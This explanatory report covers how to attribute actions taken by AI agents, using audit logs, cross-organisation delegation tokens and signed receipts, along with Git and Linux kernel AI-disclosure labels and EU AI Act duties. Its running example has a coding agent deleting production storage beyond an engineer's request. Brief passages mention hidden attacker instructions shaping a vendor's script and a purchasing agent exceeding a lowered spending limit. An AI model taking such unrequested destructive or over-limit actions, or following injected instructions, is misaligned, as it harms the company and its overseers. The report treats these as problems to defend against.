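These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new dates:

| High-risk systems | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and some biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

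Older guidance may still list 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The delay came partly because standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies need, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

The rules cover systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Companies often replace the model behind an agent, and it isn't obvious whether regulators will treat that as a significant change.

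The coding agent that cleans up storage is probably not high-risk, so these articles would not have required the company to log the deletion. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 leaves most of the log's contents unspecified. It lists required fields only for certain biometric systems, which must log the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It does not require other systems to log both an agent and its principal, and it does not mention signatures or hash chains. A company could therefore keep its logs for the required six months and still be unable to identify who deleted a bucket.

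### Employees' privacy

Detailed records matter most when someone blames an employee. In the bucket case, the engineer's defence is that the request covered only *unused* storage, and the prompt is the best evidence of that.

But prompts can reveal a lot unrelated to an incident. People ask agents questions they might be embarrassed to ask a manager, paste in customers' details, and mention illness or family problems when rearranging their work. Timestamps show when employees start, stop and take breaks. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that agents' records can also expose the data an agent processed, and its reasoning where the model makes that available. Employees who expect managers to read everything may switch to agents the company doesn't know about, which would leave it with fewer records.

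Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how companies collect and keep evidence, rather than as a sixth part of auditability. Their point about missing fields suggests that a company could apply this limit by listing the rules it needs to check and keeping the fields those rules require, such as the actor, principal, action, target, time and approval. It could then delete full prompts sooner or protect them more strongly.

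A company can put a hash of the prompt in the audit log and store the prompt elsewhere. An investigator who obtains the prompt can recalculate its hash and compare it with the logged one to confirm that nobody has changed the prompt. The company can delete the prompt when its retention period ends without breaking the hash chain, because the chain contains only the hash. After that, investigators cannot recover the prompt from the hash.

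Anyone who has the hash of a short or predictable text can often work out the text by guessing. If a field contains a four-digit employee number, for example, they can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. The recorder can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it, then storing that value with the protected content.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting sensitive content and trace identifiers so that only a named auditor can read them. The recorder encrypts a prompt with the auditor's public key, so the log's administrators can store it but not read it. Employees then have to trust the auditor, and losing the auditor's private key could make the evidence unreadable. A company could reduce both risks by dividing the key between, say, the security team and an employee representative, and keeping a sealed backup.

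Even when records are encrypted and hashed, registering a hash with an outside transparency service reveals that an interaction took place at about that time. The company can reveal less by registering one Merkle root an hour for all its records, but then an administrator has up to an hour to change an entry before a receipt protects it. Hourly registration seems adequate for ordinary reads, while a deletion or payment may justify its own immediate receipt.

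Access rules should limit who can read the records that remain. For example, an investigator might be able to search by trace identifier but need a second person's approval to open a prompt, with both the search and the approval logged. The rules should also say whether managers may use the records to judge performance. If they may, employees have good reason to see the audit log as surveillance, and the company may face further legal duties. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers, so using such a system to analyze the audit log could bring the company under the Act even if the coding agent does not. Article 26 would then require the employer to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system.

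## What happens when an agent calls another organisation's agent

Hash chains, receipts and retention rules protect the company's own records, but the clean-up script came from outside the company. When the coding agent asked the vendor's agent for help, part of the work moved into another *trust domain*, meaning the set of systems whose identities one organisation issues and vouches for. The company's identity system does not identify the programs in that domain, and its recorder does not capture what they do.

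Kühlewind and Birkholz give an everyday example of the problem. A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket and no right to cancel. The user can't tell whose agent made the mistake, so they don't know whom to ask for a refund.

### What the company can record

The company can record its own side of the exchange in full:

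| The company can record | The company can learn only from the vendor |
|---|---|
| The request, word for word | What the vendor's agent passed on to others |
| The script and its hash | Which model, program or person wrote it |
| When the request left and the reply arrived | What happened in between |
| The vendor's authenticated identity | Which outside agents or contractors the vendor used |

Agents of different organisations can connect through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google published in April 2025. Each agent publishes an *Agent Card*, a file listing what the agent can do and how callers must sign in. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) observe in *Who Governs the Machine?* that A2A delegations grant real access across organisational boundaries but lack accountability that anyone can verify cryptographically.

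If the vendor's agent sent the request to another firm's coding model, added a fragment from a public repository and had a contractor test the result, the company would receive the same kind of reply as if the vendor's agent had written the script alone. The vendor may not know everything that went into the script either. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, cites UK government research on MCP servers, the programs through which agents reach many of their tools. Signs of AI authorship in these servers rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. The vendor's agent may therefore depend on a tool that another agent wrote for an owner the vendor has never dealt with.

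### Where the chain breaks

Reid and colleagues use the term *broken attribution chain* for cases in which each organisation logs its own agents but nobody can join the logs. The company's log might record `codebot/infrastructure/session-417` and the vendor's `customer-8812`. If the vendor's system starts a new trace for every incoming request, no shared identifier connects the two entries. Matching field names can also mislead, because one organisation may use a word such as "authorised" to mean that a person approved the step, while the other uses it to mean that the token was valid.

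Plain API keys preserve less information about who made a call. An API key is a fixed secret that identifies an account, so if the coding agent uses one to call the vendor, the vendor can log the company's account but has no verified name for the engineer or the agent. The same problem arises if the vendor's agent then uses a key to call a model provider. Sweeney, an engineer who builds a product for delegating credentials to agents, raised this problem in a reply to Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal. Some services accept only a browser cookie, and Sweeney asked for a form of receipt that works with or without OAuth.

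Even where every hop uses OAuth, the nested `act` claims survive only if each server copies them. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) lets servers add, change or remove claims when a request crosses into another domain, and it does not define a format for the claims they carry over. Servers need some of this freedom because one person may be `johndoe@a.example` in one organisation and `doe.john@b.example` in another. But it also means that a token with a valid signature can be missing earlier actors.

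Summaries lose information that no token format can restore. The engineer asked for *unused* storage to be removed. If the coding agent then asked the vendor for "a script that deletes storage buckets", the vendor's agent never received that limit and could reasonably have returned a script that didn't check whether buckets were in use. Information can also be lost in the response. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, describes a coordinating agent that condenses a worker agent's output into "the agent decided X". A reader cannot tell from that line whether the worker followed an instruction or made its own choice. *SARC* requires the coordinator's trace to include the worker's full attribution details, which the vendor would have to supply here.

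Some vendors keep no such details, perhaps because storage costs money and no customer asked for them. Others have records but won't share them, because the records contain other customers' data, reveal how the product works or show that the vendor was at fault. The company often can't tell whether a vendor has no records or is withholding them.

Finally, organisations shorten chains on purpose. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that audit information sent to an outside party reveals roughly how large a workflow is, who took part earlier and how the steps fit together. They suggest replacing the chain at the boundary with an opaque identifier, a value whose meaning only the sending organisation stores. The vendor might receive `ref-59c2` instead of the names of the engineer and the coding agent. This loses much less than deletion, because the company can still look up the value and rejoin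 the chain if it has kept the mapping. But if the vendor hides its own suppliers in the same way, the company depends on the vendor to reveal them.

### The argument against guaranteed attribution

If the vendor proves its identity and signs the script, the signature establishes only that the vendor's system released those exact bytes, according to *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026). The signature is equally valid if an attacker's hidden instructions shaped the script or if somebody else wrote it.

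The vendor's agent may have written the script, or a contractor's agent may have written it and the vendor's agent forwarded it unchanged. The company receives the same bytes, signature and accompanying records either way, so no test of that evidence can show which agent wrote the script. Stronger cryptography at the company wouldn't help, because only the vendor and the contractor witnessed the events that differ.

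This argument assumes that the vendor can leave the contractor out of its records. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that their architecture does not protect against a hostile service that won't record its part, or against collusion among the operators in every role. If the people who run the agents, the services, the audit store and the transparency log all agreed on a false history, an auditor would find consistent records with valid signatures and have no accurate copy to compare them with.

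Collusion on that scale is far-fetched in a case like a deleted storage bucket, but vendors commonly have no record of which supplier wrote a script, even when everyone acts in good faith.

The argument rules out only a method that identifies the producer regardless of what the vendor does. Attribution between companies may still usually work, because most vendors have little reason to hide which tool wrote a clean-up script, and many would answer if a customer asked.

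### What full cooperation restores

Now suppose that every party signs what it sends and receives, attests to the software it runs, and opens its records to an auditor. Most of what the company wanted comes back:

| What every party does | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Signs its messages | The contractor sent this script to the vendor, and the vendor sent it to the company | Whether the signed statements are true |
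| Attests to its software | Which program handled the script, and in which configuration | Where the program's input came from |
| Opens its records | Whether the two ends of each exchange agree | Exchanges that both ends left out |

The contractor now holds a signed copy of its exchange with the vendor, so the vendor can't remove the contractor from the history unless the contractor agrees to stay hidden. Any two companies would now have to cooperate to give a false account of an exchange between them, whereas previously the vendor could have done so alone.

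This is still not a guarantee, because signed records can be false, or accurate but incomplete. For example, an employee of the contractor could ask a chatbot for the script in another window and paste the answer into an attested program. Every signature, measurement and log entry would be genuine, but none would show the chatbot's involvement. The company also cannot verify from outside that everyone is cooperating. It can only discover that someone isn't when two records disagree or an expected one is missing.

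So the parties that take part in the scheme can attribute work among themselves by cooperating. The attribution is guaranteed only if they have named everyone else who contributed.

### How losses accumulate

If a request passes through five hops, and each hop independently keeps the chain intact with probability 0.95, the whole chain survives with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. At 0.90 per hop, that falls to 59%. A 99% chance of keeping the whole chain intact would require about 99.8% per hop.

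Nian and colleagues propose two measures for this. *Attribution completeness* is the fraction of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain, and *attribution chain depth* is the average depth recovered. In the example, completeness is 77%. An auditor who follows the chain from one end to the first break recovers 4.3 of the five hops on average, or 3.7 at the lower success rate. Incomplete chains can therefore still be useful, although they always lack the hops farthest from where the auditor started.

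The assumption of independence is doubtful. If all five organisations use the same agent software and it drops earlier actors, all five hops fail together, and Reid and colleagues expect organisations to rely on many of the same commercial providers. If each hop still succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain could survive between 75% of the time, if no two hops failed on the same request, and 95%, if every hop failed on the same requests. If each hop succeeds 90% of the time, the range is 50% to 90%.

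A bigger problem with using averages is that investigators care about the requests that went wrong. A vendor that answers 95% of routine questions about its records may answer far fewer after an expensive deletion, when the records could show that it was at fault. An attacker can also choose a route through organisations that log poorly. For serious incidents, the real figure could be well below any the calculation produces.

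### Carrying identity into the other organisation

Identity chaining, the method that Schwenkschuster and colleagues describe, tells the vendor who is calling. For the coding agent's request, it would work like this:

1. The coding agent finds the vendor's authorization server.
2. It exchanges its current token at the company's identity system for a signed *grant*, addressed to the vendor's server.
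3. It presents the grant to that server.
4. The vendor's server checks the company's signature, identifies the engineer and issues an access token for the vendor's own services.
5. The coding agent uses that token to call the vendor's agent.

The organisations have to set up trust beforehand, usually by exchanging the keys that verify each other's signatures. The grant should be short-lived, and in the draft's example it lasts 60 seconds. Schwenkschuster and colleagues also recommend addressing the grant to a single server, so that the vendor can't use it to pose as the coding agent to a third company. If the request continues into another domain, the procedure starts again there.

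Identity chaining is the technical remedy closest to becoming a finished standard. In August 2026, the draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues was awaiting final editing before publication. If both companies adopt it, the vendor can log the engineer and the coding agent by name, and the two companies can match their entries more easily. However, the identities are sent with the request, not the response, so the engineer's company learns nothing about who wrote the script it gets back.

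### Signed delegation chains

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a history of signed records to the token. Each record shows who delegated, to whom and when, and can include the limits that applied. The identity system must sign every record, and the draft recommends that the delegating agent sign it too. With both signatures, the identity system can't invent a delegation on its own, and the agent can't later deny one it made. The draft also advises identity systems to ask the user before high-risk operations, such as deleting data, and before a delegation to another organisation unless an existing agreement covers it.

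The draft is unclear about what happens to signatures at the boundary between organisations. In one passage, services check each record against the key of the server that issued it. In another, the receiving organisation's server re-signs all the earlier records. The second approach would replace the company's signature on its own records with the vendor's, and a compromised vendor server could alter any record that lacked an agent's signature. A company that adopts the design should therefore require agents' signatures.

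Long chains also make large tokens. Liu and colleagues estimate 500 to 1,000 bytes per record, so five hops could add 5 kilobytes, and many web servers accept only 8 kilobytes of headers. They recommend a default limit of five hops. A token can instead link to a stored chain, but then the evidence depends on whoever stores the chain. This version of the draft covers only straight chains. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation among agents can also branch and merge. This version expires on 8 December 2026 unless a newer one replaces it.

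A more basic limit in the case of the deleted bucket is that even a perfect chain would leave out the vendor's agent, because it supplied a script but received no authority. The chain would have been much more useful if the company had let the vendor's agent delete the buckets directly.

### Receipts that both companies sign

A receipt for the script would fill part of that gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a kind of dispute in which companies would need one. An agent delegates a task to another organisation's agent, harm follows, and the organisations disagree about whether anyone authorised the action. A neutral third party must be able to verify who asked whom without trusting either side.

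In Liu and Yu's design, the software that hosts the vendor's agent hashes each output and signs a record of it with a key the agent cannot access. When work passes from one organisation to another, both sign the same description of the link, which includes the hash of the output.

The second signature protects against a stolen key. In a simpler design, only the vendor signs, and its record contains a hash of the company's earlier record. Someone who stole the vendor's key could then attach a malicious script to a request that the company never sent to the vendor. If both must sign, this forgery fails because it lacks the company's signature.

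Liu and Yu tested the design on one laptop, with three programs standing in for separate organisations. In each task, one agent found another through its Agent Card and called it over A2A, and the second agent used a tool and a small language model to write its answer. All 30 tasks with double signatures passed verification, and a forged claim signed with only the called agent's key failed. Tasks with double signatures averaged 813 milliseconds, compared with 771 for tasks without evidence. Those with a single signature averaged 826, so some of these differences are probably noise. In a separate test on three AWS servers, creating the evidence took about 3.7 milliseconds and checking it took about 5.0.

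The overhead is evidently small, although the AWS figures leave out encrypted connections and the key-management services that a company would normally use. The tests also can't show how well the scheme would work between real companies with different software and conflicting interests.

The calling organisation has to be online to add its signature, and if it refuses or takes too long, the delegation stops. If both signers collude, or an attacker has both keys, a forged link passes verification. In all the designs that Liu and Yu compared, anyone with an organisation's key can also rewrite the record of steps inside that organisation. The receipt would prove that the vendor released `cleanup.sh` in reply to this request, but the company would still have only the vendor's account of anything earlier.

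### Contracts on logging and disclosure

A company can negotiate contract terms now, without waiting for a standard. Reid and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on the meaning of important terms, on incident reporting, on who will arbitrate disputes and on what will count as evidence. Otherwise, recovery can stall while each side insists that its own agent acted correctly. For a vendor whose agent writes scripts, the contract might require the vendor to:

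- keep signed records of each request for a fixed period, and suspend deletion after an incident
- name the outside agents, models and contractors that it uses
- hand over the relevant records within a set number of days
- impose the same duties on its own suppliers
- accept a stated consequence if it can't produce a record

Unlike signatures, the last term lets the company recover its money from the vendor when the vendor's records are missing, without proving who wrote the script. It also gives the vendor a financial reason to keep good records.

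Companies can also use contracts to guard against vendors withholding records later. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe an arrangement in which each agent's audit store sends its records to the other's during the exchange, over the connection the agents are already using. The company would then have the vendor's records before anyone had a reason to change them. The vendor could still leave things out, since it runs the store that produces the records.

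Enforcing a contract is slow and can't restore a deleted storage bucket. The contract also doesn't bind the vendor's suppliers unless the vendor has passed the terms on to them, and a small customer may have no power to negotiate with a large model provider.

Good records do not settle every dispute. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000 and, a few days into the negotiations, lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, agrees a price above the new limit. Both companies could have complete logs and still disagree about whether the buyer must pay.

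### Restricting which outside agents may be called

The company can also restrict its agents to approved vendors, such as those that have accepted its terms on records. The restriction belongs in a gateway or the network settings, because an agent may not follow a rule that exists only in its instructions. Reid and colleagues add that an agent should treat any web address it receives from another agent as information, not as a place to connect to. Otherwise, the vendor's agent could refer the coding agent to one the company had never approved.

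Such a list matters most on the open internet, where no common rules bind the participants. Reid and colleagues explain that a company there may not know whom the other agent works for, or even whether the other party is an AI agent.

Restricting agents this way makes them less useful, since an agent that can consult only three vendors will sometimes miss the one with the right answer. The restriction also covers only the first call, so an approved vendor can still call agents that the company would have refused, unless the contract forbids it.

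The company therefore also needs to limit what an outside party's work can do. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) includes such a limit for incoming requests. Each organisation vouches only for its own agents, and the receiving organisation checks and logs every request. In the paper's example, a request from another organisation may read records but never write them. The company could likewise have its coding agent run any outside script under a role that cannot delete production storage. The script could not then have deleted the invoices in `prod-invoices`, no matter who had written it.

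## Labelling code and content when it is made

The company could have traced `cleanup.sh` more easily if the vendor's agent had labelled the script when creating it. Developers and publishers can attach labels to source code, finished programs, documents and images. Labels on source code usually go in Git, the software that most developers use to store code and its history.

### What a Git commit records

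Git saves each set of changes as a *commit*. Suppose the coding agent had saved the vendor's script in the company's code repository just before running it. The commit would look something like this, with shortened hashes:

```
tree 9d1e04
parent 41fc7a
author Engineer <engineer@company.example> 1794492360 +0000
committer Engineer <engineer@company.example> 1794492360 +0000

Add storage clean-up script

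Assisted-by: LLM
```

The `tree` value is a hash of the files, and `parent` is the hash of the previous commit. The long numbers give the time, 14:06:00 UTC. The last line is a *commit trailer*, a labelled line at the end of the message. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI model behind coding agents. Git identifies the commit by a hash of all this information. Because this includes the parent's hash, a repository's history forms a hash chain like the one for log entries.

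| Field | Where the value comes from | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Git's settings on the machine, or whatever the caller types | Only which name the machine used |
| Committer | The same, on the machine that created this version of the commit | Only which name that machine used |
| Times | The machine's clock, or a typed value | Little without other evidence |
| Message and trailers | Free text | What a person or program wrote about the change |
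| Signature (optional) | A private key | Someone or something with access to the key signed exactly this commit |

The author and committer often differ when a maintainer adds a change that someone else sent in. In the example, both fields name the engineer because the agent used the engineer's settings. This resembles impersonation in the storage log but doesn't require a credential, since anyone can create a commit with the engineer's name and email address on their own computer. A hosting service such as GitHub provides better evidence because it authenticates and can log the account that uploads the commit.

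A signature is harder to fake, but it is easy to misread because it shows control of a key, not who wrote the code. Many developers set Git to sign every commit automatically, so an agent on an engineer's laptop may get the engineer's signature without the engineer noticing. A hardware key that needs a touch for each signature would show that somebody was there, but even a person who signs deliberately may be signing code that came from a colleague, a website or a model. If the company gives the agent its own signing key and keeps the engineer's key out of its reach, signatures can at least show which of them made the commit.

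### Bot accounts and trailers

| Label | Example | What it indicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | `copilot-swe-agent[bot]` | The agent made the commit under its own account | It may not show who assigned the task |
| `Co-authored-by` | `Co-authored-by: Claude` | A tool contributed to the commit | It doesn't show how much the tool wrote |
| `Assisted-by` | `Assisted-by: LLM` | Someone used AI for the change | It usually depends on the contributor's honesty |

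*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) identified AI-written commits from account logins, author emails, author names and `Co-authored-by` trailers. These signals work well for research because few people would bother to fake them. In a dispute, an investigator should give the most weight to a bot account's login, if the hosting service authenticated it, because anyone can type the other three.

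Developers created the `Co-authored-by` trailer for people who work on a change together, and some coding agents now use it to credit themselves. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) checked samples of labelled commits by hand and had to separate those an agent had written from those a person had written with an agent's trailer attached. `Assisted-by` indicates only that a person did the work with help.

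### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most servers, shows how hard such labels are to maintain. Kernel developers email their changes, called patches, to maintainers, who review them and pass them on. The need for a rule was already apparent in August 2025, when *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) described a maintainer who had accepted a patch and was surprised to learn that it was made with an LLM.

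At a summit later that year, maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, wrote up the agreement in *[PATCH v2] docs*. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and makes the final decision on what enters it, merged the policy on 10 February 2026, according to the file's *History log*.

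*AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, forbids AI agents from adding a `Signed-off-by` trailer. A contributor uses this trailer to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under its licence. Under the policy, only a human can legally do this. The human must also review all AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, and take full responsibility for it. A sign-off therefore identifies the person responsible for a patch, whether a human or an AI wrote it.

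The kernel's policy first called for the agent's name and the model's version, as in `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus`. On 1 July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing both with `LLM`. Brauner objected that the kernel's history had become a free advertising platform for AI companies, and saw no use for the name and version. Theodore Ts'o, in a message quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026), added that some developers use unreleased products whose names aren't public.

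Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied with two reasons for naming the model, both from earlier discussions. Developers could find the commits that might be affected if a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, or if a model turned out to be prone to a certain type of security flaw. Corbet wouldn't guess whether either would ever prove useful. Both reasons are good in principle, but a search of the kernel's history would find only the commits whose authors had named the model. Corbet counted just 706 commits with any `Assisted-by` tag in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total.

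Other maintainers cared less about the model's name than about whether or how a contributor had used AI. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) wanted to keep the tag, whatever it contained, as a signal to review a patch differently. He said that if people lied about it, "that's on them". Laurent Pinchart (2026) thought that most participants wanted above all to know *how* a contributor had used AI. A reply to Corbet's message of 22 July suggested the format `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. A reviewer would learn more from this than from the model's name, since `LLM` alone could mean that AI had translated a commit message or written a complete piece of software.

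By August, the development version of the Linux kernel documentation had adopted Brauner's shorter format, which was just `Assisted-by: LLM` followed by any specialised analysis tools. The change didn't resolve Brauner's larger objection, that most people outside the core group ignored the rule. At least one maintainer was also removing the tags before applying patches. In October, Levin, who had written the original policy, proposed dropping the tag. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10% of 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 carried it, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left out the tag deliberately.

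Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. Pinchart still wanted clear expectations, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds rejected rules against particular tools and argued that developers should understand their code. That is a sensible standard for accepting a patch, but it doesn't help anyone who later needs to find out how the patch was made.

Reports differ on whether Linux has dropped the rule. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) treats the matter as settled at the Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October. Linuxiac reported on 16 October that several prominent maintainers supported the patch but nobody had merged it, so the written rule was still `Assisted-by: LLM` on that date. Torvalds may have merged the patch since, so contributors may want to check the current file.

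Maintainers still want the information when a patch arrives. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a suggestion from a summit report by the news site LWN that contributors put it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers would learn as much as before. But Git doesn't store the email, so anyone investigating a commit years later would have to find it in the mailing list's archive.

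The post also warns that US copyright law may not protect the kernel's AI-generated code, and that without labels, nobody could separate that code from the rest and the kernel's open-source licence would become unenforceable. This seems too strong, since people wrote most of the kernel before coding agents existed. Still, labels can matter for deciding who owns code as well as who is to blame for it.

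### Recording who wrote each line

A trailer applies to a whole commit, so a reader can't tell whether the agent wrote two lines or two thousand. Agent Trace, a draft format that the maker of the Cursor code editor published in January 2026, records the origin of ranges of lines. A shortened record for the script might look like this:

```json
{
  "timestamp": "2026-11-12T14:06:00Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "b72e90" },
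  "tool": { "name": "codebot" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "cleanup.sh",
    "conversations": [{
      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "example/model-1" },
      "ranges": [{ "start_line": 1, "end_line": 40 }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The `revision` is the commit's hash. The contributor can be human, AI, mixed or unknown, and the record can link to the conversation in which the agent produced the lines. To find the origin of line 12, a developer runs `git blame`, which lists the commit that last changed each line, then looks up that commit's record.

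This record would be wrong about lines 1 to 40 of the clean-up script. The vendor's agent supplied them, but the coding agent put them into the file, so the coding agent's software labelled them as the work of its own model. The opposite mistake is possible if the engineer copies code from a chatbot in a browser, because the editor registers a paste and may label the lines as human-written. The format records how text entered a file, which often but not always indicates who composed it.

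Ordinary work on the code can also break the connection between a line and its record:

| What someone does | What happens to the record |
|---|---|
| Edits a line | `git blame` points to the new commit, even if the edit changed one character |
| Reformats the file | Every line that the formatting tool touched points to the formatting commit |
| Rebases, which replays commits on top of newer code | Git gives each replayed commit a new hash, so records with the old hashes no longer match |
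| Squashes several commits into one | One new commit replaces them, and its record has to combine theirs |
| Copies lines to another repository | The lines arrive without their record |

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, addresses rebasing and squashing by keeping line-level records in Git *notes* and rewriting the notes when the commits change. Notes attach information to a commit without changing its hash. This works on a machine where Git AI is installed. But if a developer squashes and merges with the hosting service's button, the service creates the new commit on its own servers, and the company needs a separate step to carry the records over.

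Copying is harder to deal with. Agent Trace allows a record to include a hash of the lines, so software that has the original records could recognise an exact copy, but not one in which a variable had been renamed.

A company that needs only to find the right conversation could put the agent's session name in a trailer in the commit message, such as `Agent-Session: codebot/infrastructure/session-417`. The trailer normally survives rebasing, which keeps the message, and may survive squashing if nobody deletes it from the combined message. Rebasing doesn't preserve signatures, because a signature covers the old commit, so whoever rebases has to sign the new one.

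### Linking a program to its source

Most users never see the source code, only the program or package that a build system makes from it. An attacker who controls the build system can add code that appears in no commit. Attackers did this to SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, in a breach discovered in 2020.

*Build provenance* is a signed record of how a build system produced a file. Developers often write it in the format of in-toto, an open framework for securing the steps by which software reaches its users. An in-toto statement identifies a file by its hash and attaches information to it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what that information should include for a build. If the company packaged the clean-up script with other tools, the statement might contain:

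| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | The SHA-256 hash of `storage-tools-1.4.tar.gz` |
| Source | The company's repository at commit `b72e90` |
| Build instructions | The workflow file that the build service followed |
| Builder | The company's build service |

Before installing a package, a user's software can recalculate the package's hash, check the builder's signature, and confirm that the source and builder are as expected. SLSA's first build level requires only that provenance exists. The second requires a hosted build service that signs the provenance. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from the build steps.

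Even at the highest level, the evidence goes back only as far as the commit. It links the package to specific source code and build steps, but doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent wrote that code. Commit `b72e90` still lists the engineer as its author because of the settings on a laptop. SLSA has also added levels for source repositories, and the highest requires review by two trusted people. Their approval shows that the change was reviewed, but either of them could have pasted in code from anywhere.

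In-toto statements can carry other kinds of information, so a company can also use them to record what produced a commit. The platform that runs the coding agent could sign a statement that session 417 produced commit `b72e90`. This would be better evidence than a trailer, which anyone with access to the repository can write. The statement would still omit the vendor's agent unless the platform also recorded where the script came from.

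### Signed credentials for documents and images

For images, video, audio and documents, the main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Its records, called Content Credentials, work as follows:

1. A program creates an image and lists what it did, including whether it used a generative AI model.
2. It calculates a hash of the image.
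3. It signs the list and the hash with a key whose certificate identifies the signer.
4. It stores the result in the image file.

A viewer's software checks the signature, recalculates the hash and displays the history. If someone edits the image in a program that supports the standard, that program adds its own signed record, which refers to the earlier one. The signer is usually the company that makes the tool. Credentials can therefore show that a company's image generator made a picture without revealing who requested it or whether that was an agent.

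Credentials are easy to lose, often by accident. A screenshot contains the pixels but not the signed record. Converting a file to another format or uploading it to a site that compresses images may remove the record, and text copied from a PDF doesn't carry the PDF's credentials. The result looks the same as content that never had credentials. If someone edits a file in a program that ignores the standard, the record may remain but with a hash that no longer matches, in which case the viewer gets a warning.

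To make an image's credentials last longer, some publishers store a copy of them online and hide a watermark in the image that software can use to find the copy.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. Systems that only assist with standard editing, or that don't substantially alter the user's input, are exempt.

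Organisations that use AI systems have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, so the duty now covers those systems too.

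Article 50's marking duty helps people recognise artificial content, but it does little for attribution because a compliant mark doesn't have to identify the model, the user or the principal. The article doesn't mention source code, so its relevance to a script like `cleanup.sh` depends on whether regulators treat code as text.

### How often people use labels

Two large studies have counted AI labels on public code. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, searched GitHub for commits from 2023 to 2025 whose messages contained keywords such as "copilot" or "ai generated", with at most 1,000 results per keyword. This produced 14,300 commits from 7,393 repositories, which Kraishan sorted with 77 text patterns:

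| Category | Example | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit credit | "generated by Copilot" | 4,215 | 29.5% |
| Implicit credit | "ChatGPT helped" | 142 | 1.0% |
| Mention only | "Adding Copilot support" | 9,260 | 64.8% |
| No AI keyword | | 683 | 4.8% |

Kraishan adds the first three rows together and reports AI usage in 95.2% of commits. That figure can't measure usage, because the search selected commits that mention AI, and a developer can add Copilot support to a product without using Copilot to write it. The 29.5% also doesn't show how often developers disclose AI help, because the search would have missed nearly all commits by developers who didn't disclose it, since their messages lacked the keywords. Among the 4,357 commits that gave AI any credit, 97% credited it explicitly.

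Commits that mentioned Claude gave explicit credit 80.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for Copilot. Claude Code can add its own trailer, so much of this gap probably comes from product settings rather than users' honesty. Product settings may also explain much of the rise in explicit credit from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% in late 2025.

Kraishan also found that explicit credit to AI brought 23% more questions and 21% more comments from other developers, but no more hostility. Developers who hide their use of AI for fear of a backlash may be overestimating the risk. It isn't clear which projects this applies to, because Kraishan describes a minimum of 100 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) per repository, but 92.8% of the commits came from repositories with fewer.

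Khosravani and Mockus searched more broadly, using World of Code, a research collection that covers more than 180 million repositories. They looked for four kinds of trace: bot accounts, standard text in commit messages, tool names that developers add to their author names, and configuration files for particular agents. They checked 495 detections by hand.

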